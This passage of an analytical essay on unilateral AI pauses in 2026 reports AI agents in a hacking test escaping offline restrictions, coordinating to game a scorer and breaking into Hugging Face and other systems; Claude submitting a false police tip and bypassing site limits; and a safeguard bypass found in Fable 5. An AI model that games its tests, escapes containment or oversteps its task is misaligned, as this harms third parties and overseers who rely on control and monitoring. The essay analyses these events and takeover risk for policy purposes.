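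Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few months" means three, the delay uses up nearly half of a typical lead over another American company, but only an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over Chinese companies.

### Google's release of Gemini 4 Neon

Google kept releasing models. On 18 November it began rolling out Gemini 4 Neon, a model for frequent, complex tasks, according to Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon for coding and science tasks* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports that it was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks and replaced one that Google had introduced on 1 October.

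Neon ranks third on a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, just behind larger and slower models, and first on the firm's index of coding agents, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. Artificial Analysis described the gain over Carbon, Google's flagship, as small. But anyone who found Anthropic's existing models inadequate in late November could switch to a close competitor the same day. The Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users by August.

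Neon competes with the models that Anthropic has finished and is holding back, and is not a replacement for the one it delayed. Neon came out 12 days before Amodei's announcement, and Anthropic was only due to start training the delayed model in November, so that model would not have been on sale that month anyway. Its replacements will be whatever Google, OpenAI and others are selling when it would have come out.

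How much of the harm competitors replace depends on who is ahead by then. Suppose again that replacement rises evenly from 0 to 1 as a follower catches up. If Anthropic were three months ahead of everyone, replacement would average only 0.23 over a six-week delay, which would prevent most of the harm the new model would have done in that time. If another company were level with Anthropic, replacement would be 1 from the first day and the public would gain nothing. The crowded rankings suggest that the second case is closer to the truth, at least for harms such as fraud that require only a good general model.

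The replacement could also be less safe than the original, as critics of pausing have long argued. Google reports that Neon went beyond its assigned task in 0.09 per cent of cases in safety tests and has the same protections against severe misuse as Carbon. Nobody can compare these results with those of a Claude model that does not exist yet, but Google doesn't appear to be ignoring safety.

Competitors also replace some of the protection that is lost in a pause. Google is offering vetted security professionals a version of Neon that finds and repairs flaws in code. Defenders can use it while Anthropic withholds its newest models, so they lose less than they would if only Anthropic had a strong model.

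### The commitment that Anthropic dropped in February

Anthropic gave up a commitment to pause alone nine months before the delay. Its Responsible Scaling Policy dates from 2023, and the second version, from October 2024, still committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this commitment when it took effect on 24 February.

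The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company wrote of the more demanding industry-wide measures: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also set itself public goals for safety and promised to grade its own progress, but said these were not hard commitments.

Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others trained and deployed models without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public, and the world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

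The policy allowed some delays. An appendix on competitors sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as models able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
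| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong case that its risks are contained | Match or exceed their safety, and delay as needed until it can |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first commitment resembles the surgical pause described earlier, in which a leader uses its lead to work on safety. The second applies only if competitors are already careful. Neither covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is when people outside the company would most want somebody to stop. This also seems the most likely situation if leading companies are only a few months apart.

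Anthropic later softened this. In version 3.1, of 2 April, it added that it might consider pausing in other circumstances, and described the change as mostly a clarification. By version 3.4, in force from 8 July, the company said in the appendix that it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer, even in cases the table does not cover. The November delay looks like a use of that discretion, because the first commitment requires clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up. Anthropic could hardly have had such evidence with Google and OpenAI so close behind or level.

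### Whether the delay refutes the argument

The delay undermines part of Anthropic's February argument by showing that a company can pause for six weeks without losing its ability to do safety research. Anthropic moved more people into that research, continued its smaller-scale work, and kept selling its existing models. There is also no sign that the least careful developers began to set the pace, though it is too soon to expect one.

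Kaplan's claim is also too broad if "anyone" includes the people closest to the company. The policy's argument is about risk to the whole world, where a competitor's carelessness can cancel out Anthropic's care. It applies much less to the theft of Anthropic's weights or a model misbehaving on Anthropic's network.

However, a six-week delay is a weak test of what a long pause would do. If Anthropic halted indefinitely, it would eventually lose its lead and probably the revenue and staff that its safety research depends on. Amodei still holds that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he believes that companies can build it safely. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His position is consistent if a short delay with a definite purpose can help where a long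 one would not. How long a delay can last and still help probably depends on how far ahead the company is.

A delay that a company chooses is less dependable, though, than one it has promised. The old policy required Anthropic to stop whenever its safeguards were inadequate, no matter how much it lost by stopping. The new one lets it wait when it judges that it won't lose too much by waiting. Users and staff got some protection in November, but they cannot count on it next time, when the race may be closer.

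### Marketing, a gift to rivals or too little

The blog Tech Trenches argues that the delay is marketing, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The 14-day rule has a similar weakness. It forbids capabilities research for two weeks but allows safety research, and the company itself decides which is which. The blog also notes that a fact included among the risks to investors in October became evidence of safety leadership after the stock listing in November.

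These are fair complaints about verification, but the author accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Outsiders also have some access. METR's researchers have reviewed internal data and interviewed staff, and Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access like an employee's. They could in principle check the dates and the rule and, if Anthropic let them, publish what they found.

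Others complain that Anthropic is slowing down while its competitors speed up. Freedom Bunker remarks sarcastically that China will surely follow its example. It also quotes a reaction that contrasts Amodei, who called for government limits, with Google, where Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic partly concedes the point, having warned investors in its filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. But if Chinese companies are six months or more behind, a six-week delay is too short to give them the lead.

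Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects more to the legislation Amodei proposes than to the delay. He argues that the law would give officials a kill switch over AI with no check on the officials themselves, and that rules only large companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from newcomers. If he is right, Anthropic could profit from a slowdown it presents as a sacrifice. This is a reason to be suspicious of the proposed law, but the voluntary delay gives Anthropic no such advantage, because it binds nobody else.

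Other critics think Anthropic is doing far too little. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with several of Amodei's legislative proposals and thinks the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. But his *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) calls Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". He thinks the company is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, while also trying to lead on safety, and that it draws others into both races. For anyone who shares this view, or who agrees with the employees who want training to stop, a delay that ends in January mostly postpones the danger. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic held back Mythos for about four months earlier in the year, much longer than the minimum delay it announced in November.

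### Rivals and customers by December

Amodei's case for acting alone relies on others following, which he calls a race to the top and describes as working through recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for a company in the lead, but each week of a pause shrinks that lead and so weakens the company's influence on others.

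By early December there was little sign that the delay had changed rivals' plans. OpenAI had already slowed down for its own reasons. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that in August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in part of its training and said that its largest planned training run remained on hold. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that in late September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

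Anthropic revealed its summer pause a few weeks after OpenAI's. Both companies had recently disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, which is a more obvious explanation for the pauses, although one company may have made it easier for the other to stop. KTVU lists similar disclosures by Meta in August and Google in September, but Google then released four models in seven weeks.

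On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. It wrote that pausing its own training had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it must make such decisions without knowing what standards its rivals apply. The timing suggests that the two companies were moving in the same direction, although OpenAI also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI and did not announce a matching delay.

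Customers probably noticed little. The models they were using stayed available, and those who wanted something newer could use Fable 5.2 or Neon. Customers may notice the delay later in 2027 if competitors release a new generation of models before Anthropic does.

Investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, to $106.45. Some of the rise came from the index provider MSCI adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy the stock.

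## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026

OpenAI paused its largest training run in the summer of 2026 because of an accident. In July, hundreds of its AI agents (copies of a model that work on a computer by themselves, sometimes for days) broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that runs a platform where developers share models and data. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do this. Hugging Face had no part in training or testing the models, and it could not have avoided the attack by holding back its own AI work.

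### A hacking test that went wrong

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, a model must exploit a given flaw in a piece of software and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to a research model that the company had never planned to release.

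The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which turned out to be impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline, but some agents stuck on impossible tasks got around both restrictions, found each other and set up a message board.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reading what the agents had written. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the board, sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work of cheating on the test. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

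In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents were looking for the test's solutions. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the flags by cheating, but they had read the published description of ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how the flags were obtained. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

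Some agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task and attacked it anyway. A few refused to take part, and some sabotaged the transfer of private data.

The numbers are approximate because the investigators had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators wrote that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admitted that, while editing, they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

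### The damage, and who noticed

The intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no sign that the intruders had altered the public models and datasets that users download. Dubach adds in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that they got into a small set of code repositories. Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace its credentials.

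Besides attacking Hugging Face, the agents used four accounts on four other online services and took control of an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, was running. They then attacked OpenAI itself, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI's customers lost no data.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The AI it uses to sort through security alerts flagged the intrusion within days. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement, but it did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and the company made the connection to the Hugging Face attack a day later. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’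 in wake of OpenAI attack* cites Reuters sources who said that OpenAI knew nothing until the attack was over, which fits OpenAI's own dates.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, but the people who handled it did not realise the agents were communicating.

Hugging Face's staff closed the holes and shut the agents out. But a large share of the agents stopped early on 12 July, when their test runs ended for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. It is therefore unclear how much longer the attack would otherwise have lasted.

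### Whose pause would have prevented it

If Hugging Face had used less AI, it would have been worse off. Its staff had AI agents go through more than 17,000 recorded events, and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. They first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines. OpenAI board member Paul Christiano said more generally in November that not using AI carries risks when other people, companies and countries use it, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

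OpenAI could have prevented the attack if it had paused early enough. It trained the research model in May and June. By July, halting training would have been too late unless OpenAI had also stopped testing the models it already had. OpenAI had not released the research model to the public, but that did not prevent the attack. A pause in May would still have left OpenAI with GPT-5.6 Sol, an existing model that played a smaller part in the attack and copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset.

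Measures much less drastic than a pause might have prevented the attack. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT can cut the rate at which a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. These are OpenAI's own estimates, made after it improved the monitor with the incident in mind, so they may be too favorable. But a company in a race is likely to skip such tedious work, and OpenAI extended its monitoring after the incident, while part of its training was stopped.

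Pausing alone has an advantage against accidents that it lacks against misuse, because nobody seeks a replacement for a prevented accident. If OpenAI withholds a model that would have helped fraudsters, they can use a competitor's. But if OpenAI had not run the test, no other company's agents would have broken into Hugging Face that weekend instead. Replacement (r in the formula for harm avoided) was therefore close to zero, and a pause would have prevented nearly all the harm from this event.

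A pause by OpenAI alone would not have prevented other companies' accidents. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records, and Fortune (2026) reports that in 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic dates the earliest incidents to April, before OpenAI had begun training the model behind the Hugging Face attack.

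These cases were less alarming in one respect, though probably not for the company whose website Claude attacked. Claude did not have to break out. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

For potential victims, loss of control is close to a weakest-link problem. Hugging Face was only as safe as the worst-contained experiment at any company with a capable enough model. The same was true inside OpenAI, which monitored many of its main training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests that led to the attack. The comparison is imperfect because careful developers have accidents too, so each one that stops removes some risk. But the number of possible weak links is growing, and OpenAI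 expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar capabilities soon.

### Accidents in the developer's own country

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more incidents. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on live websites, both in tests and in internal use, and that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Many of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (Geo News, 2026) reports that in two cases Claude obtained public data without paying the usual fee.

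On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model filled in the tip form, writing that it might have information about a killing and had seen someone who matched a description. The tip was marked as spam and never reached detectives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The police learned of it from Anthropic in October and called the delay unacceptable. If the tip had reached detectives, it could have wasted their time or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

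Anthropic is an American company, and most of the known victims of these accidents were American too, probably because American developers test their models largely in English, on a web full of American sites, and their staff and suppliers are mostly nearby. A pause by American developers would therefore spare Americans some harm that foreign companies would not immediately cause instead. That harm has been small so far, but avoiding it is a real benefit of pausing alone.

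This benefit has two limits. Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025, so a halt in building new models would not have stopped the false tip. Cutting off web access during tests would have stopped it. The developer's own country is also not always the first to be harmed. In June, an OpenAI model looking up spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria failed to find the figures and broke into a Medicare statistics service, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*. OpenAI said in an apology, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack by rogue AI agent*, that the model retrieved internal files and credentials but no patient records.

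An Australian pause would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaching Australian government websites. The government did not hear about the breach until almost three months later, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). In response to the government's complaints, OpenAI promised help with cyber defences from a $1 billion fund and agreed to send its chief strategy officer to answer questions before a parliamentary committee.

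### How much worse it could get

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He worries about a more capable swarm of agents that behaves just as badly. Writing in September, he thought that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, but gave no probability for this scenario.

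In September, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). These figures imply that he expects the yearly risk to grow, because a steady 4 per cent a year would come to only 11.5 per cent over three years. By November he was calling the three-year risk of an AI takeover "high". He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens in the world, and that trying to stop them would be as futile as one person trying to stop the US Army.

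In his introduction to Christiano's lectures, Wiblin describes the Hugging Face attack as following almost the same course as an attempted takeover (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). In his view, the main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and did not try to take over completely. Christiano thinks the risk would be about 50% if companies built AI as fast as they could.

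Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI escapes human control and wipes out humanity. Jensen Huang, the former head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed a 10 per cent figure from Hinton as "not grounded on science", according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026).

Huang has a point, since Christiano himself says that he has no mathematical model and that any number is a subjective opinion. But nobody has a scientific basis for a figure near zero either. Both sides also have financial interests. Huang made his fortune selling AI chips, and some safety organisations raise money more easily when people are alarmed, as Infobae notes.

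The Hugging Face attack showed that hundreds of agents can cooperate for days on something no human asked for, without the company running them noticing. But the agents also kept getting in each other's way, and they attacked because of a scoring rule that did not exist. The attack doesn't settle the argument. Someone whose estimate started at 1 per cent should probably raise it a little, but it is hard to see how the attack alone could raise it to 15.

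### One developer fewer

People who disagree about the numbers can still work out roughly what share of the risk one pause removes. Suppose n developers each have a probability p of causing a worldwide disaster in a given year, independently of each other. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If one developer stops, the chance falls by p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. This is slightly less than p because the pause makes no difference in a year when another developer causes a disaster anyway.

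With p at the same invented 2 per cent as in the earlier example, the results are:

| Developers | Yearly risk if all continue | Yearly risk if one stops | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0% | All |
| 2 | 4.0% | 2.0% | About half |
| 5 | 9.6% | 7.8% | 19% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 16.6% | 9% |

For five developers, even the small drop from 9.6 to 7.8 per cent could matter a great deal. In a country of 10 million people, if the disaster would kill one person in ten, the pause would save about 18,000 lives a year on average. People everywhere else would get the same reduction in risk without giving anything up.

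A pause by one of five developers would not make anyone safe. If the risks stayed the same for ten years, the pause would lower the chance of a disaster from 64 per cent to 55 per cent.

A country can reduce the risk more than a company can, because it can stop every developer on its territory. If three of the five developers were American and the United States stopped all three, the yearly risk would fall from 9.6 to 4.0 per cent.

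The same method works with Christiano's figures. If his 15 per cent over three years came from five equally risky developers, a pause by one of them would lower it to about 12 per cent. His 50 per cent estimate would fall to 43 per cent. Someone with Huang's view could start with a much smaller number, and the pause would still remove about a fifth of it.

### Why the risks are neither equal nor independent

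Developers are unlikely to be equally dangerous, and a careful one is more likely to volunteer to pause than a reckless one, although its pause lowers the total risk less. If four developers each carry a risk of 2 per cent and a very careful fifth carries 0.5 per cent, the fifth's pause lowers the total by less than half a percentage point. If the fifth is reckless and carries a risk of 6 per cent, its pause lowers the total by 5.5 points.

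The effect of a pause depends on how capable each company's models are, as well as how careful the company is. The leader may be the only company with a model strong enough to cause a worldwide disaster. Suppose its risk of causing one is 8 per cent a year, and one follower reaches the same capability and yearly risk after six months. The total risk over the year is 11.8 per cent if both carry on, but 4.1 per cent if the leader pauses for the year and the follower still takes six months to catch up. The pause removes about two-thirds of the year's risk because it eliminates the risk until the follower catches up and roughly halves it afterwards.

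A pause may also fail to eliminate the pauser's own risk if it starts only after the company has built a dangerous model. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) reports Christiano's worry that if a company built a very powerful system and then delayed deploying it for safety reasons, there would be a good chance that it would leak or be stolen.

The assumption that the developers' risks are independent is also doubtful, because developers make the same mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran hacking tests without their usual safeguards, and both found that their models tend to get around an obstacle when they should stop. All four of Anthropic's cases came from a single outside partner, and a partner that works for several companies could cause the same accident at each of them. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a shared flaw leads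 to disaster no matter which developer pauses, and that the five developers' separate risks bring the total to the same 9.6 per cent. If one developer pauses, the total falls only to 8.7 per cent, which is half the reduction in the original example.

Accidents can also make other developers safer. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, as soon as it found signs of similar trouble in its own records. The Indian Express reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said after Amodei's September essay that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier. If a small accident at one company lowers everyone's risk for a while, the yearly chances are not independent, and multiplying them as if they were overstates the danger. It is unclear how long the caution lasts. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the attack's investigators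 called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

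## Claude Mythos and Fable, withheld by their maker and then suspended by the US government

Keeping a model from the public did not prevent OpenAI's accident, but it should work better against misuse. Two events in 2026 tested this with Anthropic's strongest models. From April, the company offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. In June, three days after launching two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it switched them off in response to a US government order. Neither event stopped Anthropic from building new models.

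### A model for defenders only

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic decided not to sell the model to the public. Its Project Glasswing programme gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also offered them up to $100 million of free use. It expected similar models to spread soon and wanted defenders to fix what flaws they could first.

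*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes an independent test in which the model attacked a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. But nobody was defending the network, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

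US agencies with access to Mythos have tested it for digital espionage as well as defence, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*.

### How long the lead lasted

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI released one, GPT-5.5, within 23 days. When the institute published its results for GPT-5.5 on 30 April, the software developer Willison (2026) noted that the institute had found it comparable to Mythos Preview and that it was already on general release.

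GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of the AI Security Institute's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which did better. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the newer version's results on simulations of a company network and an industrial control system.

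| Model | Company network | Industrial control system |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 in April, 3 of 10 in May | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to distinguish 3 successes from 2, or even 6 from 3 with much confidence. The institute's shorter tasks had also become too easy to show a gap between the models, which both solved nearly all of the longest ones. Anthropic may therefore have kept some lead into May, but not the kind it had expected.

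Anyone could use GPT-5.5, but the public version had strict safeguards against its use for hacking. OpenAI offered versions with fewer safeguards only to cyber defenders it had vetted.

The formula for harm avoided gives a rough estimate of how much harm Anthropic prevented by withholding the model. The estimate assumes that an unprotected Mythos Preview would have done harm evenly over the 63 days before Fable 5 came out, and that replacement rose steadily from 0 to 1 over the first 23 days and stayed there. Under these assumptions, replacement averaged 0.82, so withholding the model prevented less than a fifth of the harm. The true share was probably higher, because GPT-5.5's safeguards made it much less useful to criminals than an unprotected Mythos Preview would have been.

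The security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, Anthropic withheld little that attackers could not already get. The institute's results don't directly contradict him, because carrying out a 32-step attack is a different skill from finding flaws. But they show that Mythos Preview could carry out such an attack in early April, which no earlier model had done.

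### What defenders repaired

On 22 May Anthropic reported in an update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. At one bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

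Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 such projects and had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had repaired 75. One of the repaired flaws, in an encryption library that billions of devices use, would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to repair, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

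*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, reviewed Anthropic's public records in late summer, nearly five months after the launch. The main record listed only 202 of 26,153 findings as fixed, though Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421. Claude had also exaggerated the danger, rating 91.5 per cent of the findings as serious, while the maintainers who checked the same findings rated 51.3 per cent as serious.

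These records appear to leave out what partners repaired in their own products, so they understate the programme's effect. For open-source software, though, even the higher number is small compared with the nearly 3,900 serious flaws Anthropic expected its scans to find. At 421 repairs every five months, maintainers would need almost four years to fix them, even if they worked on nothing else. The pace will probably rise as maintainers receive more reports.

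### Fable 5 and the June directive

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, passes questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8 (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to members of Glasswing.

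On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. American citizens could have kept using the models, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, writes that this appears to be the first time the US government has forced a commercial AI product offline.

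The government acted because researchers at Amazon had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Fortune (2026). Officials were less worried about other companies' models because none surpassed the standard Mythos had set, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). They wanted the government's national security systems to be ready before anyone released a model at that level. A source familiar with the government's thinking said it would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Officials had also lost confidence in how Anthropic chose its partners after learning that a South Korean telecoms company suspected of ties to China had received access to Mythos,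 according to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor, known flaws, which it said other public models could also find. Testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards, and none had found a method that defeated them broadly. Anthropic doubted that any developer could make a model impossible to misuse, and argued that the government's standard would stop almost every new release in the industry. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

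The two sides were partly talking about different risks. Anthropic described what the Amazon researchers had got out of the model, while the government worried about what a better method might get out of it. Amazon's involvement makes the warning more credible, since Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and had little to gain from embarrassing the company. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, so politics may have played a part. But in late June the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners, so the administration's concern was not only with Anthropic.

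### How access returned

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day.

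Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new filter, which blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests. The company also promised to give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to lend them staff and computing power, and to tell officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards. These promises may do more for Americans' safety than the suspension did, because they apply to every such model from now on.

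Nobody has shown that the suspension averted any harm. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, which suggests that users were fairly safe before the order. Still, the government could have been right to act on a small risk. If, hypothetically, criminals had a 1 per cent chance of fully defeating the safeguards during those weeks, and would then have done $10 billion of damage, the suspension avoided $100 million in expected harm. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. With 200 million users, that benefit is 50 cents each, and many would probably have paid more than that to keep the model.

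### What users and attackers could turn to

Users who lost Fable 5 on Friday evening could carry on with any of Anthropic's older models, such as Opus 4.8, or switch to GPT-5.5 or Google's models. It is unclear how many left Anthropic altogether.

Attackers had the same alternatives. Anthropic tested whether other models could reproduce the Amazon researchers' results. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among those that found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do this too, including the small and much older Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with access to the report can repeat the test. The suspension therefore gave no protection against the harm the researchers had demonstrated, because replacement was 1 from the first day.

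Other models would have been much less able to replace Fable 5 in causing the harm that the government feared. Anthropic said that no other model could match Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting flaws, so an attacker who fully unlocked Fable 5 would have gained a capability that was not for sale elsewhere. The government also slowed the arrival of a substitute by restricting GPT-5.6, which a company acting alone could not have done. It could not restrict Chinese developers. Their best models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, though they are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

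### The defenders who lost Mythos

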